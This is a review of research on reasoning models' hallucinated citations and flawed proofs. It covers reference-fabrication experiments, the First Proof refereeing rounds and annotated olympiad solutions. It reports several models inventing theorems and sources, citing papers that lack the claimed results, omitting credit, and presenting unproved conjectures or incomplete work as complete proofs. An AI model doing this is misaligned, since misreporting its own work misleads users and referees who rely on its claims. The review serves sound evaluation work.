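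Yao and colleagues call these losses hallucination, but they measured accuracy, which counts abstentions, confident wrong answers and failures to finish an answer all as wrong. In one of their examples, DeepMath-Zero was asked for a line from the television series *House of the Dragon* and repeated the same false quotation in its trace until it reached its length limit, so it failed without giving the user a false answer.

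The paper calls this behaviour "flaw repetition" and attributes some of the errors to it and to "think-answer mismatch", in which the final answer disagrees with the trace. Asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, one model tentatively settled on Freddie Keppard in its trace but then answered Fred Hager without hedging, so a reader who saw only the answer would not have known about the doubt. The paper lists Keppard as correct. The well-known band of that name was Jelly Roll Morton's, so the trace and the answer key both look wrong, but the mismatch is real.

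A model grader checked the wrong answers of three reasoning models for flaw repetition and mismatches. On SimpleQA, it found flaw repetition in 17.8% of the wrong answers from DeepMath-Zero, which was trained only with reinforcement learning, and in 5.6% of those from GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both kinds of training. It found mismatches in 4.6% and 1.0%, respectively. Even for DeepMath-Zero, more than three quarters of the wrong answers showed neither behaviour, and most wrong answers followed from a trace that was itself wrong.

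A deeper proposed explanation is that one-sided training damages calibration. To test this, Yao and colleagues asked each question ten times, measured the model's confidence as the share of replies that gave the most common answer, and compared that with its accuracy. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero and shrank from 0.146 to 0.12 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, as the explanation predicts.

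A second, much less convincing experiment trained a classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer would be right. Nine of the ten reported classifier accuracies exactly match the models' own TriviaQA scores, and one is 15.5% on a yes-or-no task where random guessing would get 50%. It looks as if someone copied the wrong numbers into the table.

### Real papers with false details

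*Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (Niimi, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison for references. Niimi ran GPT-5.2 with reasoning on and off, and Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on and at its minimum. Niimi asked the models for ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics, or 250 references per model and setting. The prompt required a volume, issue and page range for every article and allowed no explanation, so the models had no way to abstain. Niimi chose topics in which the best-known papers appeared at conferences rather than in journals. Twenty students then looked up each reference in Google Scholar.

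A model in this position can break the rule by listing a real conference paper and correctly labeling it as one, which Niimi counts as a constraint violation. It can also claim that the paper appeared in a journal, which he calls distortion, or fabricate a paper. In one distortion, a reference gave Autoformer's title and authors correctly but placed the paper, which is about forecasting and comes from the NeurIPS conference, in *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering*, with an invented volume and pages.

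| | GPT-5.2, reasoning off | GPT-5.2, reasoning on | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Distortion | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Fabrication | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |

(One of Niimi's tables gives 8.8% for GPT-5.2's fabrications without reasoning, but his count of 20 in 250 makes it 8.0%.)

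Niimi concludes that reasoning models replace honest violations with distortions that are hard to detect. Distortion did roughly double in both models, but he does not say what replaced most of the violations. If the three categories do not overlap, the share of references with none of these faults rose from about 12% to 65% for GPT-5.2 and from 21% to 49% for Gemini. Those references are real journal articles, as the prompt requested, though some had wrong details. For GPT-5.2, violations fell by 61.6 percentage points while distortion and fabrication together rose by 8.8, so reasoning mostly helped it find papers that satisfied the request.

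Reasoning did not stop either model from inventing papers. With reasoning on, fabrications rose from 20 to 27 for GPT-5.2 and from 15 to 30 for Gemini. The GPT-5.2 difference could easily be chance, while the Gemini difference was significant by the usual test. That test treats the 250 references as independent, but they came in lists of ten, so the evidence is weaker than it appears. Of the 57 papers invented with reasoning on, 25 were surveys or reviews, whose titles are easy to make up for any topic. One was "Privacy-preserving knowledge distillation: A review and outlook".

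Niimi also scored the accuracy of each reference's details, whether or not the reference obeyed the journal rule. With reasoning, fully accurate references rose from 140 to 166 of 250 for GPT-5.2 but fell from 158 to 123 for Gemini. Niimi did not examine the traces, so it is unknown whether they contain any mention of altering a reference.

### When a check cannot decide

Looking up references by hand limits the size of a study. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, automated the work and checked 17,443 citations. They wrote 144 questions of the form "What evidence supports ...?", 24 on software engineering and computing and the rest on other fields, from medicine to the humanities. Four models answered each question without search under five prompts. The basic prompt asked for a paragraph with five citations. Of the other four, one restricted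 the publication years, one asked for a literature survey with eight citations, one told the model not to claim access to memorised training documents, and one combined all three.

For each citation, software searched the databases Crossref and Semantic Scholar and scored the best match:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

Each term runs from 0 to 1. References that score at least 0.85 count as existing, those below 0.60 as fabricated, and those in between as unresolved. The venue has so little weight that the distorted Autoformer reference, with its title, authors and year intact, would score at least 0.95 and count as existing.

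The table gives the share of citations that the software classed as existing.

| Model | Basic prompt | Restricted years | Survey | All demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 47.5% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 20.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 0.8% |

No model exceeded 47.5% under any prompt. Restricting the publication years lowered the rate more than any other single demand. All the date ranges ended in 2025, and half covered five years or less, so they called for papers that the models had rarely or never seen. Yet no more than 2.6% of the citations fell outside the requested years. The models followed the date instruction but mostly gave references that the software could not confirm, much as Niimi's models filled in journal volumes.

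Between 36% and 61% of the citations were unresolved, depending on model and prompt, which makes these figures hard to interpret. For Claude Sonnet under the basic prompt, 38.1% of citations existed, 15.7% were fabricated and 46.2% were unresolved. Its true fabrication rate could therefore be anywhere from about 16% to 62%, even if every other label is right.

Zhao and colleagues narrowed this range by checking 100 citations by hand. Of the 35 that the software had left unresolved, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real, and the human checkers could not resolve the other 15 either. If the same proportions hold for Claude Sonnet, its fabrication rate rises to about 37% and its share of real citations to about 43%, with 20% still unresolved. Across all models and prompts, the correction gives fabrication rates of 33% to 75%. Each of these percentages is less reliable than the ranking of the models,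 because the sample of 35 is small (16 in 35 is compatible with anything from 30% to 62%) and pools all four models. An unresolved citation from Claude Sonnet may well be more likely to be real than one from LLaMA 3.1-8B.

Fabrication was far rarer in Niimi's study, at no more than 12%. His models were newer, and he asked for famous papers on broad topics. Such papers are mentioned many times in training text. Zhao and colleagues asked for evidence on specific claims, which is closer to what a mathematician needs from a citation in a proof. They did not check whether the existing papers supported the claims, so the share of usable citations must be lower than the share of papers that exist.

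### Comparisons that hold the model fixed

Few of these results isolate the effect of reasoning. The PersonQA models differ in size and training, and Zhao and colleagues did not vary reasoning. Most of Yao and colleagues' pairs start from roughly the same model, but one of the two has had a whole course of added training, so the pairs compare training recipes. Only Qwen3-32B was tested with reasoning both on and off. With reasoning on, it answered about 40 more questions correctly on SimpleQA and about 700 more on TriviaQA, but the paper does not report whether the remaining responses were wrong answers or abstentions.

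Niimi's experiment is the other comparison of reasoning on and off, or close to one. Artificial Analysis also compared more and less reasoning by running Claude Fable 5.2 at several effort settings. From "high" to "max", accuracy rose from 77% to 79% and the net score from 64 to 67. Wrong answers therefore stayed at 12 or 13 per 100 questions, a difference within rounding.

This evidence suggests that reasoning helps models recall somewhat more, but it doesn't show that reasoning reliably makes them invent less. When a prompt demanded references and ruled out abstaining, the models invented more references with reasoning on, though only Gemini's increase was clear. Turning reasoning on or off mostly changed results by a few points in either direction. The hallucination rate fell by 41 points between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, both reasoning models, so whatever OpenAI changed between those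 releases had a far larger effect than turning reasoning on or off did in any of these tests.

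## Mathematicians refereeing AI proofs: the First Proof rounds

Software like that of Zhao and colleagues can confirm that a cited paper exists, but it usually takes a specialist to decide whether the paper contains the theorem a proof needs and whether that theorem applies. First Proof, a project eleven mathematicians started in February 2026, has run three rounds in which specialists read AI proofs of research results.

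*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which each round has ten problems that mathematicians met in their own research and solved, but whose proofs they have not made public. Models may search the web, because the answers should not be there. Most of the first ten problems were lemmas from larger papers, with proofs of about five pages or less. The test therefore covers only the last stage of research, after someone has worked out what to prove.

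The secrecy is imperfect. A very short sketch of one first-round proof had been on its author's homepage for some time, and the main idea for another answer was in an older paper. A model can also find a published proof of something similar and adapt it, which made credit a recurring issue in later rounds.

### The February pilot

In the first round, the organisers published their questions, kept the answers encrypted for about a week and invited anyone to try. They set no grading scheme and wrote that the questions were not yet a benchmark. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, they found some of the solutions nearly impossible to check and could not always tell how much of the work humans had done. The round therefore gives no error rates. Its useful evidence is the organisers' comments on their own trials of Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which they ran once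 with a prompt that allowed web search and once with one that discouraged it.

On Andrew Blumberg's question in algebraic topology, several runs attributed non-existent lemmas to Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel, whose work is real, and one run invented a paper and credited it with the result. The best answers to the same question were close to correct, with some details sketched or garbled, so a user who ran it once could have received a nearly correct answer or one with invented sources.

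Martin Hairer contributed the question about a measure from quantum field theory that Gemini 2.5 Flash later answered by appealing to a "fundamental result". Hairer saw the same false premise in his trials, with the wrong answer correctly deduced from it. In another answer, ChatGPT relied on the sketch from his homepage, which had the right conclusion, but wrongly described it as a detailed proof.

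ChatGPT 5.2 Pro correctly reduced Paul Nelson's question to showing that a certain integral is not zero. It then relied on a "standard Howe-vector existence result", which includes a condition that Nelson says never holds. In the answers to his question, Shmuel Weinberger found a false theorem about fixed points, which he refuted with a map that shifts every point of a line by the same distance.

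Two other comments describe better behaviour. When Daniel Spielman asked whether a certain constant exists, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro replied that it could not answer and gave a correct upper bound on the constant instead. Tamara Kolda judged the best answer to her question in numerical linear algebra more efficient than her own, but it did not cite the source of its main idea. She found that source with a web search.

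### Thirty referees and four systems

The second round, in June 2026, was a formal benchmark. Nature called it the first test to combine research-level problems, no overlap with training data and formal grading by mathematicians. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the method and results. Contributors supplied problems with proofs of up to eight pages, and each wrote a statement beforehand on how novel and difficult the proof was. A human expert refereed each human proof.

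The organisers also tried the problems on several models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. None solved any of the final ten. The organisers discarded two other problems because a model found a result in the literature that quickly gave the answer. The success rates below therefore apply to problems that these models had already failed to solve, and would probably be higher for an ordinary sample of lemmas.

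Four systems took part. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered each problem directly, while the other three were harnesses from academic teams. First Proof ran all four itself, with one attempt per problem, 24 hours in total and no human help. This produced 39 solutions instead of 40 because errors in OpenAI's service prevented one harness, ProofCouncil, from answering Problem 6.

Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard to grade the solutions under random animal names. Two or three of them read each solution, and the editors chose one of four verdicts. "Essentially flawless" meant that the only objections were to style. The choice between "minor revisions" and "major revisions" depended on whether the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix the error without checking the fix. "Reject" meant that the strategy was not clearly salvageable. A comprehensible and correct proof could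 not receive a verdict worse than "minor revisions", however bad its citations were.

| System | Main base model | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| B: UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| C: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | – | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| D: Princeton Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

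If the two best verdicts count as a pass, 17 of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credits the best system with "six or seven" problems. ProofCouncil had passing solutions to six, and the possible seventh is the one problem for which it submitted no solution, which both ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness solved.

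### Detail in the wrong places

According to Abouzaid and colleagues, referees repeatedly complained that the solutions explained routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest one, either calling it standard or citing papers that did not contain it. An and colleagues had noticed the same pattern in their tests of QED.

Problem 8 shows both versions. It asked whether a symmetry of one mathematical structure, the lattice of flats of a matroid, extends to a larger structure. In solution 8C (the number is the problem and the letter is the system), ChatGPT 5.5 Pro spent a long time on easy material. At the crucial step it gave one vague paragraph, appealed to insufficient standard arguments, and cited important works in the field that were unrelated to the claim.

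ProofCouncil's solution, 8A, called its crucial claim a known fact and cited two sources for it. One source proved a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true, but they found no proof of it in the literature and agreed that writing one would take substantial work. They debated asking for major revisions but rejected the solution. Even if somebody later proves the claim, the solution still left it unsupported and attached false citations to it.

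The word "standard" sometimes covered for a missing proof, but ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 9 used it for real results from recent papers. The bibliography listed those papers, but the text did not cite them where it used the results. The mathematics was correct and the solution passed, although the referees found it harder to check.

### The theorem that Guth did not prove

Larry Guth's Problem 4 concerns maps between four-dimensional boxes. Box R has sides R₁ ≤ R₂ ≤ R₃ ≤ R₄, and box S has sides S₁ ≤ S₂ ≤ S₃ ≤ S₄. The map sends R onto S, and the boundary of R to the boundary of S, covering S once in the sense that topologists call degree 1. It also never increases the area of a two-dimensional surface. The task is to prove that there is a constant k > 0 such that, whenever R₁ ≤ kS₁, at least one of these inequalities holds:

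R₃R₄ > k S₃S₄

R₁R₂R₃R₄ > k S₁ S₂^(1/2) S₃^(3/2) S₄

Roughly, if R is much thinner than S in its thinnest direction, R has to be large enough in other directions. Guth had proved this as a postdoc, in a paper he never published.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution, 4C, stated a "Quoted Theorem" essentially equivalent to the problem and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of Guth's paper *Area-expanding embeddings of rectangles*. The paper exists but contains no such statement. All three referees noticed this, and one wrote that the solution "trivially deduces the desired theorem from the one it hallucinated".

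By the definitions used here, this citation is unsupported rather than fabricated, because only the theorem is invented. Software that matches titles and authors would have accepted it. A reader who opened the paper at Proposition 9.1 could have caught the error without knowing any metric geometry. Even with an accurate citation, the proof would have assumed the result it was meant to establish.

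OpenAI's prompt may have contributed. It called for complete proofs or careful citations for every intermediate statement, and included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". These conditions resemble those in Niimi's and Naboulsi's experiments, where models had to supply references. But the same prompt produced two essentially flawless solutions, and nobody ran Problem 4 with a prompt that invited a partial answer.

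ProofCouncil made real progress on the same problem in 4A. It reduced the problem to a complicated inequality it could not prove, and stated clearly that it had not established the main result. The referees did not consider the inequality promising and rejected 4A, as they did 4C.

### Lemmas missing from their sources

Problem 3 takes non-negative weights w₁, …, wₘ that add up to 1, and independent random variables v₁, …, vₘ, each of which equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The question is for which p the inequality

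Pr(w₁v₁ + … + wₘvₘ ≥ p) ≥ p

holds for every choice of weights. Some values are easy to exclude. With three equal weights and p = 0.4, the sum reaches 0.4 only if at least two of the variables equal 1, which has a probability of 0.352. The same weights exclude every p strictly between 1/3 and 1/2, and two equal weights exclude every p strictly between 1/2 and 1.

The difficult range is p from 0 to 1/3. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who contributed the problem, proved the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. Their proof connects it to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which is almost 40 years old and only partly solved. They suspect that proving the inequality for the whole range up to 1/3 may be about as hard as that conjecture.

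In 3C, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro tried to settle the whole range with two lemmas. One compared an arbitrary weighted sum with averages of equally weighted ones, and the other estimated how often an equally weighted sum reaches its mean. The rest of the argument was straightforward and appeared correct. The model cited sources for both lemmas, but the sources do not contain them, and it didn't explain how they would follow from what the sources do contain. The referees pointed out that a slightly weaker form of the first lemma would imply a version of Csóka's conjecture, which is open, so the model had cited an unsolved problem as a known result.

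The UCLA harness used a similar pair of lemmas in 3B and also attributed them to the literature. The referees did not find the lemmas there and constructed a counterexample to the comparison lemma. Both systems used GPT-5.5 Pro, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the harness's extra rounds of checking failed to catch an error from the underlying model.

The conclusion of 3C could still be right, since Milojević and Sudakov also suspect that the inequality holds up to 1/3. A grader who compared only final answers would have had little reason to reject it. ProofCouncil claimed less in 3A, proving the inequality for p = 1/k for every positive whole number k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The referees considered the second family new and asked only for minor revisions, although ProofCouncil had missed the link to the conjecture and left out relevant citations.

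### "Everywhere" instead of "almost everywhere"

Problem 5 is about a heat equation with random noise and an extra push wherever the solution equals zero. It asks whether the process has at most one invariant distribution, meaning a distribution over states that stays the same over time. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof in 5C. It correctly showed that an invariant distribution exists, then cited a theorem to show there is only one.

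The argument needed absolute continuity to hold from every starting state. Here, this means that the process, suitably averaged over time, gives zero probability to any set of states to which the invariant distribution gives zero. The model wrote that the property held from every starting state, but the cited result guarantees it only from *almost* every one, which allows exceptions on a set of probability zero.

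The difference matters even for a simple process. Suppose a point in the interval from 0 to 1 jumps at every step to a new, uniformly random position, except that a point at exactly 0 stays there. The uniform distribution is invariant, and the absolute continuity property holds from every start except 0. But the distribution concentrated at 0 is also invariant. A theorem that covers almost every start does not rule out this second distribution, because 0 may be one of the exceptions.

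The solution had identified this property as the "key point", so the misquotation removed the problem's main difficulty. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate. The source is real and contains a theorem in nearly the same words, so a reader who checked only the theorem's subject would probably accept the citation. QED's requirement to give the exact statement is meant for cases like this.

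ProofCouncil solved the problem in 5A by a different route from the human proof and proved a stronger property in the process. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless, even though it used one important lemma without citing its source there. The UCLA harness and Momus both produced proofs with acknowledged gaps. The referees rejected both, along with 5C.

### Correct proofs without credit

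Richard Schwartz's Problem 2 was close to a result he had recently published in the *Annals of Mathematics*, that a smooth paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he replaced the smooth paper with a strip made of triangles and changed the permitted maps, so that nobody could simply quote his theorem. He wrote beforehand that a system would have to find its own proof or translate his, and that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct proof that did not resemble his own.

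Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his proof. ProofCouncil's solution, 2A, followed his paper line by line in places and reused his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and his labels B, T, D and H, but did not cite him. The second half contained a construction from six triangles that surprised and impressed the referees. The UCLA harness also reused his argument and labels in 2B. Its bibliography listed older works on Möbius bands by Sadowsky and Wunderlich, and one referee called it "pretty shocking that mine is not" there.

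Both solutions received minor revisions because their mathematics was correct. Abouzaid and colleagues add that a journal would probably have rejected 2A immediately for its lack of credit. Readers can rely on 2A to learn whether the theorem is true, but it would give them a very misleading idea of how much ProofCouncil discovered.

Momus did cite Schwartz in 2D, but its proof was wrong. It misapplied his theorem by using it directly, even though the theorem requires maps that preserve lengths and the maps in the problem do not. The proof also came close to assuming the statement it was asked to prove.

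### Counting the reference faults

The referees' reports allow a count of citation faults per solution, but not per citation. Abouzaid and colleagues list the reference problems for each solution and discuss the main ones individually. Together, the list and discussions show faults in at least 24 of the 39 solutions. At least 13 solutions had an incorrect citation, a category that includes wrong references, real sources that don't support the claim and invented material. At least 15 failed to cite relevant work, including four that also had an incorrect citation.

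Incorrect citations and missing credit tended to occur in different solutions. At least ten of the 22 solutions that failed had an incorrect citation, while at least ten of the 17 that passed had missing credit. In eight of those ten failed solutions, the incorrect citation was for a step or definition the proof depended on. One of the eight, Momus's solution to Problem 10, invented a definition of the central concept and cited a paper written before anyone had defined that concept in the required generality.

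Comparing ProofCouncil with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gives a rough test of whether a harness helps, since ProofCouncil mainly used the same model. ProofCouncil had incorrect citations in two of its nine solutions, compared with seven of ten for ChatGPT alone, and cost about 27 times as much. Each system omitted relevant work in four solutions. With so few solutions, chance could explain the difference in incorrect citations, but one would also expect these results if a harness checks the citations that are present and does not search for missing ones.

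### Separate scores and negative marks

A June verdict of "minor revisions" could mean a small mathematical gap or a serious failure to give credit, and a solution could be rejected whether its gaps were stated or concealed. First Proof addressed both problems in its third round, in October 2026. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), about 30 referees gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution, and a wrong solution could now lose points.

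*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, a score of at least 0.5 counted as a correct solution, and a system that declined a problem scored 0. If a solution could score only 1 or −1, the formula from Kalai and colleagues implies that submitting it would give a higher expected score than declining whenever its chance of being right was above 50%.

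The five systems were GPT-6 Astra on its own; a new version of ProofCouncil, built mainly on Astra; MerLean, another academic harness; Anthropic's Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5; and Humanize, which runs on the open-weight model Kimi K3. The last column of the table shows what each total would be if every correct solution had scored 1 and every other submission −1. The real scores were less extreme, so it only illustrates the effect of the rule.

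| System | Correct | Submitted, not correct | Declined | Illustrative total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| MerLean | 4 | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| Siege | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Humanize | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

Siege solved fewer problems than MerLean but would finish ahead under this rule because it declined five. A headline count of solved problems does not show this advantage. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, so the five that Siege declined were within reach of AI, but there is no way to know how many of them Siege would have solved.

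Citations were still weaker than the mathematics. According to First Proof's announcement of the results (2026), the referees found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. At least three of Astra's seven correct solutions therefore had inadequate citations. These figures don't separate false citations from missing credit, so they can't show how often Astra invented a source.

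They do suggest improvement. In June, the referees found reference faults in all but one of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten solutions and all but three of ProofCouncil's nine. First Proof also concludes that the leading models cite the literature substantially better than before. Costs fell too, to $36 for Astra and $1,888 for ProofCouncil.

### Comparing one round with another

First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and the underlying OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in the previous round. The OpenAI model rose from five to seven. ProofCouncil had six passing answers in June, so it could have risen by two to nine only if the missing answer to Problem 6 counts as a success.

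Ten problems are too few to measure progress precisely. If they were a random sample, seven successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The problems also changed, with human proofs of up to 12 pages instead of eight, and a score of 0.5 is a different standard from "minor revisions". The larger difference between ProofCouncil and Humanize is more reliable because both attempted the same problems under the same rules.

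Refereeing is also slow and expensive, which is one reason researchers have used the second-round reports to test whether models can do the grading. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports a cheaper check of its own harness, Ansatz. A second language model compared the results with the published answers, which the paper notes was not a review of the proofs. On a problem such as Guth's, where the question already contains the statement to prove, such a comparison could not have caught 4C.

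### What the referees could not see

The referees had only the finished solutions to grade. They could establish that Guth's paper lacks the theorem in 4C, but not whether the model misremembered the paper or knew that it had no proof and invented a source. OpenAI, by contrast, could look for signs of this in o1's hidden traces.

The same problem affects judgements about credit. Two solutions to Problem 1 used a technique close to one in earlier work by Dan Turetsky without citing him. A referee wrote that this would be a "serious and very concerning oversight" if the system had known of Turetsky's work, which the referee thought reasonably likely. For Problem 2, the labels copied from Schwartz leave little doubt that his paper was the source, but they don't show whether the models found it online during the test or had learned it in training.

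Some of the admissions of doubt in Momus's partial solutions may have come from the program that coordinated its calls to Gemini rather than from Gemini itself. The Momus team reported that timeouts or a similar fault had corrupted at least four of those calls, and that the program had inserted "Disclaimer" statements into the output.

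## Kinds of error found in annotated proofs and reasoning traces

First Proof's June referees had only 39 solutions to read, so they could describe each fault in their own words. Studies that count faults across hundreds of solutions have annotators apply a fixed list of error types. Most of these studies use competition or textbook problems, which more people can judge than research mathematics. Many of the models they tested are now more than a year old, so the overall failure rates are out of date.

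### Making a category scheme

Researchers usually begin by reading a batch of failed solutions and grouping the mistakes they find. They define each group and give the definitions to annotators, who may be mathematicians or a model grader. The annotators may read the written solution, the reasoning trace or both.

Researchers also have to decide whether a solution can have more than one error label. Suppose ten failed proofs each start with a small logical slip, and six of them later cite a theorem that does not exist. The reported rate of invented theorems is 0% if annotators label only the first error in each proof, and 60% if they label every error.

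Two annotators will sometimes disagree, and the raw percentage of matching labels makes their agreement look better than it is. Suppose they check 100 failed proofs for invented theorems. Both say yes to 20 and no to 60, and they split on the other 20, ten each way. They agree on 80%, but each said yes to 30 proofs, so two people labelling at random at that rate would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

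κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.52

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the ordinary correlation between two columns of yes-or-no labels, is also 0.52 here. Correcting for chance matters most when faults are rare. If two annotators each flag two of 100 proofs for invented theorems, but flag different proofs, they agree on 96% of the proofs and kappa is slightly below zero.

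### Two readings of olympiad proofs

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested eleven reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, with four attempts at each problem. Two judges with olympiad experience graded each of the 264 solutions without seeing the traces. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the eleven scored below 5%. In all but two attempts, the model claimed to have solved the problem. Both exceptions came from OpenAI's o3, which wrote that it could not give a rigorous solution.

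The judges labelled only the first wrong or badly explained step in each solution. They had four labels: logic, assumption, creativity (a hopeless strategy) and algebra or arithmetic. Logic errors were the most common. Models, including o3-mini, also often treated critical steps as trivial.

None of the four labels covers invented citations, so Petrov and colleagues describe them separately, as one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's most frequent mistakes. In all four of its attempts at Problem 6, the model cited works that the judges could not find. In that problem, cupcakes stand in a circle, and each of n people can divide the circle into n runs of consecutive cupcakes, each worth at least 1 to that person. The task is to prove that the cupcakes can be shared so that each person gets cupcakes worth at least 1 to them.

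One attempt cited a "Fair Partition Lemma" from a paper with an emoji in its title. The lemma restated the problem without the condition that the cupcakes be consecutive, so the proof would have followed immediately. But without that condition, the lemma is false for three or more people, which fair-division theorists have known since 2014. Petrov and colleagues suspect that the model learned to search the web in training and invented sources when it could not search. They did not test this, but it is consistent with OpenAI's report that o1 made up references it could not look up.

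Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *Brains vs. Bytes*, did make invention a category. They took 455 problems from the shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad and had seven evaluators read solutions by five models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The evaluators could give a solution several of six labels:

- proof by example
- proposal without verification
- inventing wrong facts
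- begging the question, or circular reasoning
- solution by trial and error
- calculation mistakes

The team lead reviewed the labels in parallel, and the group discussed borderline cases. This probably made the labels more consistent, but unlike kappa, it does not measure how often the evaluators disagreed.

"Inventing wrong facts" was the most frequent error in four models and the second most frequent in the fifth. This category covers non-existent theorems, definitions and facts, whether or not the model names a source, so its frequency does not measure how many solutions contained a fabricated citation. "Proposal without verification" was the second most frequent error overall, and often began with a phrase such as "It is easy to show that".

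The highest share of fully correct solutions was 3.8%, for DeepSeek-R1. This can't be a share of the full set of 455, because 17 correct solutions would be 3.7% and 18 would be 4.0%. It would fit 4 out of 104, so each model may have attempted only part of the set. The counts are smaller still for problems with a definite final answer. OpenAI's o3-mini answered 48.3% of these correctly, and 14.3% of the solutions with correct answers were sound, which looks like 2 out of 14.

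Mahdavi and colleagues conjecture that models invent facts because training rewarded only their final answers. Invented facts were more common on problems without a final answer, while trial and error was more common on problems with one. That pattern is compatible with the conjecture, but the type of problem also affects which mistakes are likely. Naboulsi's later comparison of training stages found that most of the rise in fabricated citations came before any reward for final answers.

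### Recall and derivation in o3-mini's traces

Raw traces from commercial models are rarely available, but OpenAI gave Epoch AI, the research group behind the FrontierMath benchmark, 29 from o3-mini at its high reasoning setting. Fourteen mathematicians analysed them. Thirteen of the traces ended in a correct answer.

The model's recall impressed the mathematicians, who gave it at least 3 out of 5 for invoking relevant results in about 66% of the traces. However, it often recalled a formula's name without the formula itself, and one mathematician saw it write "(…)" in place of the details. About 75% of the traces, or about 22, contained hallucinations, often incorrectly recalled terms and formulas. Only 16 traces ended in a wrong answer, so at least about six correct answers must have come from traces with hallucinations.

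The model was weaker at derivation. In one case it used informal reasoning to reach a correct conjecture, then relied on the conjecture to get the right answer without trying to prove it. Epoch AI calls this "cheesing" and found it in a substantial minority of the correct traces. One mathematician compared the model to a well-read graduate student who can "name-drop many results and authors" but has not absorbed the material.

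The 75% figure applies to these 29 traces and may not hold for the model in general, because OpenAI ran the test on only part of the benchmark and Epoch AI did not receive every trace.

### Ten failure modes in 200 proof problems

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, collected 200 proof problems, from junior high school to undergraduate level. Ten reasoning models tried each problem once. Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded the written solutions without the traces. It could give a failed proof any number of these labels, or "Others".

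| Failure mode | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Transformation error | The proof replaces the statement with a weaker or different one |
| Over-generalization | It draws a general conclusion from a few cases |
| Invalid construction | It uses an object that cannot exist or lacks the required properties |
| Wrong division | Its cases overlap or leave out a possibility |
| Circular reasoning | It assumes the conclusion |
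| Logic violation | A step breaks a rule of logic or algebra, such as deducing a − c < b − d from a < b and c < d |
| Hidden assumption | It applies a theorem or operation without establishing the conditions |
| Boundary neglect | It ignores endpoints or limiting cases |
| Vague argument | It relies on intuition, a diagram or the word "obvious" |
| Incomplete proof | It leaves out an essential part |

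Gemini passed between 14% and 59.5% of the proofs, depending on the model that wrote them, which left about 1,400 failed proofs to classify. The distribution of errors was similar for all ten models. Logic violations, hidden assumptions, vague arguments and incomplete proofs were the most common errors in each, although the two Gemini models had a notably lower share of logic violations and vague arguments. On harder problems, the share of hidden assumptions fell slightly, while the other three became more frequent.

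To check the grader, people marked 240 of the proofs as pass or fail. The MCC between their verdicts and Gemini's was 0.88 overall and 0.72 for the older of two DeepSeek-R1 versions. Agreement on whether a proof was correct was therefore good, but the check did not test whether people would have chosen the same labels.

At least one label, "incomplete proof", was unreliable. Guo and colleagues found that Gemini would mark a proof as incomplete for using an unfamiliar theorem, even if the theorem was a known result and the proof used it correctly.

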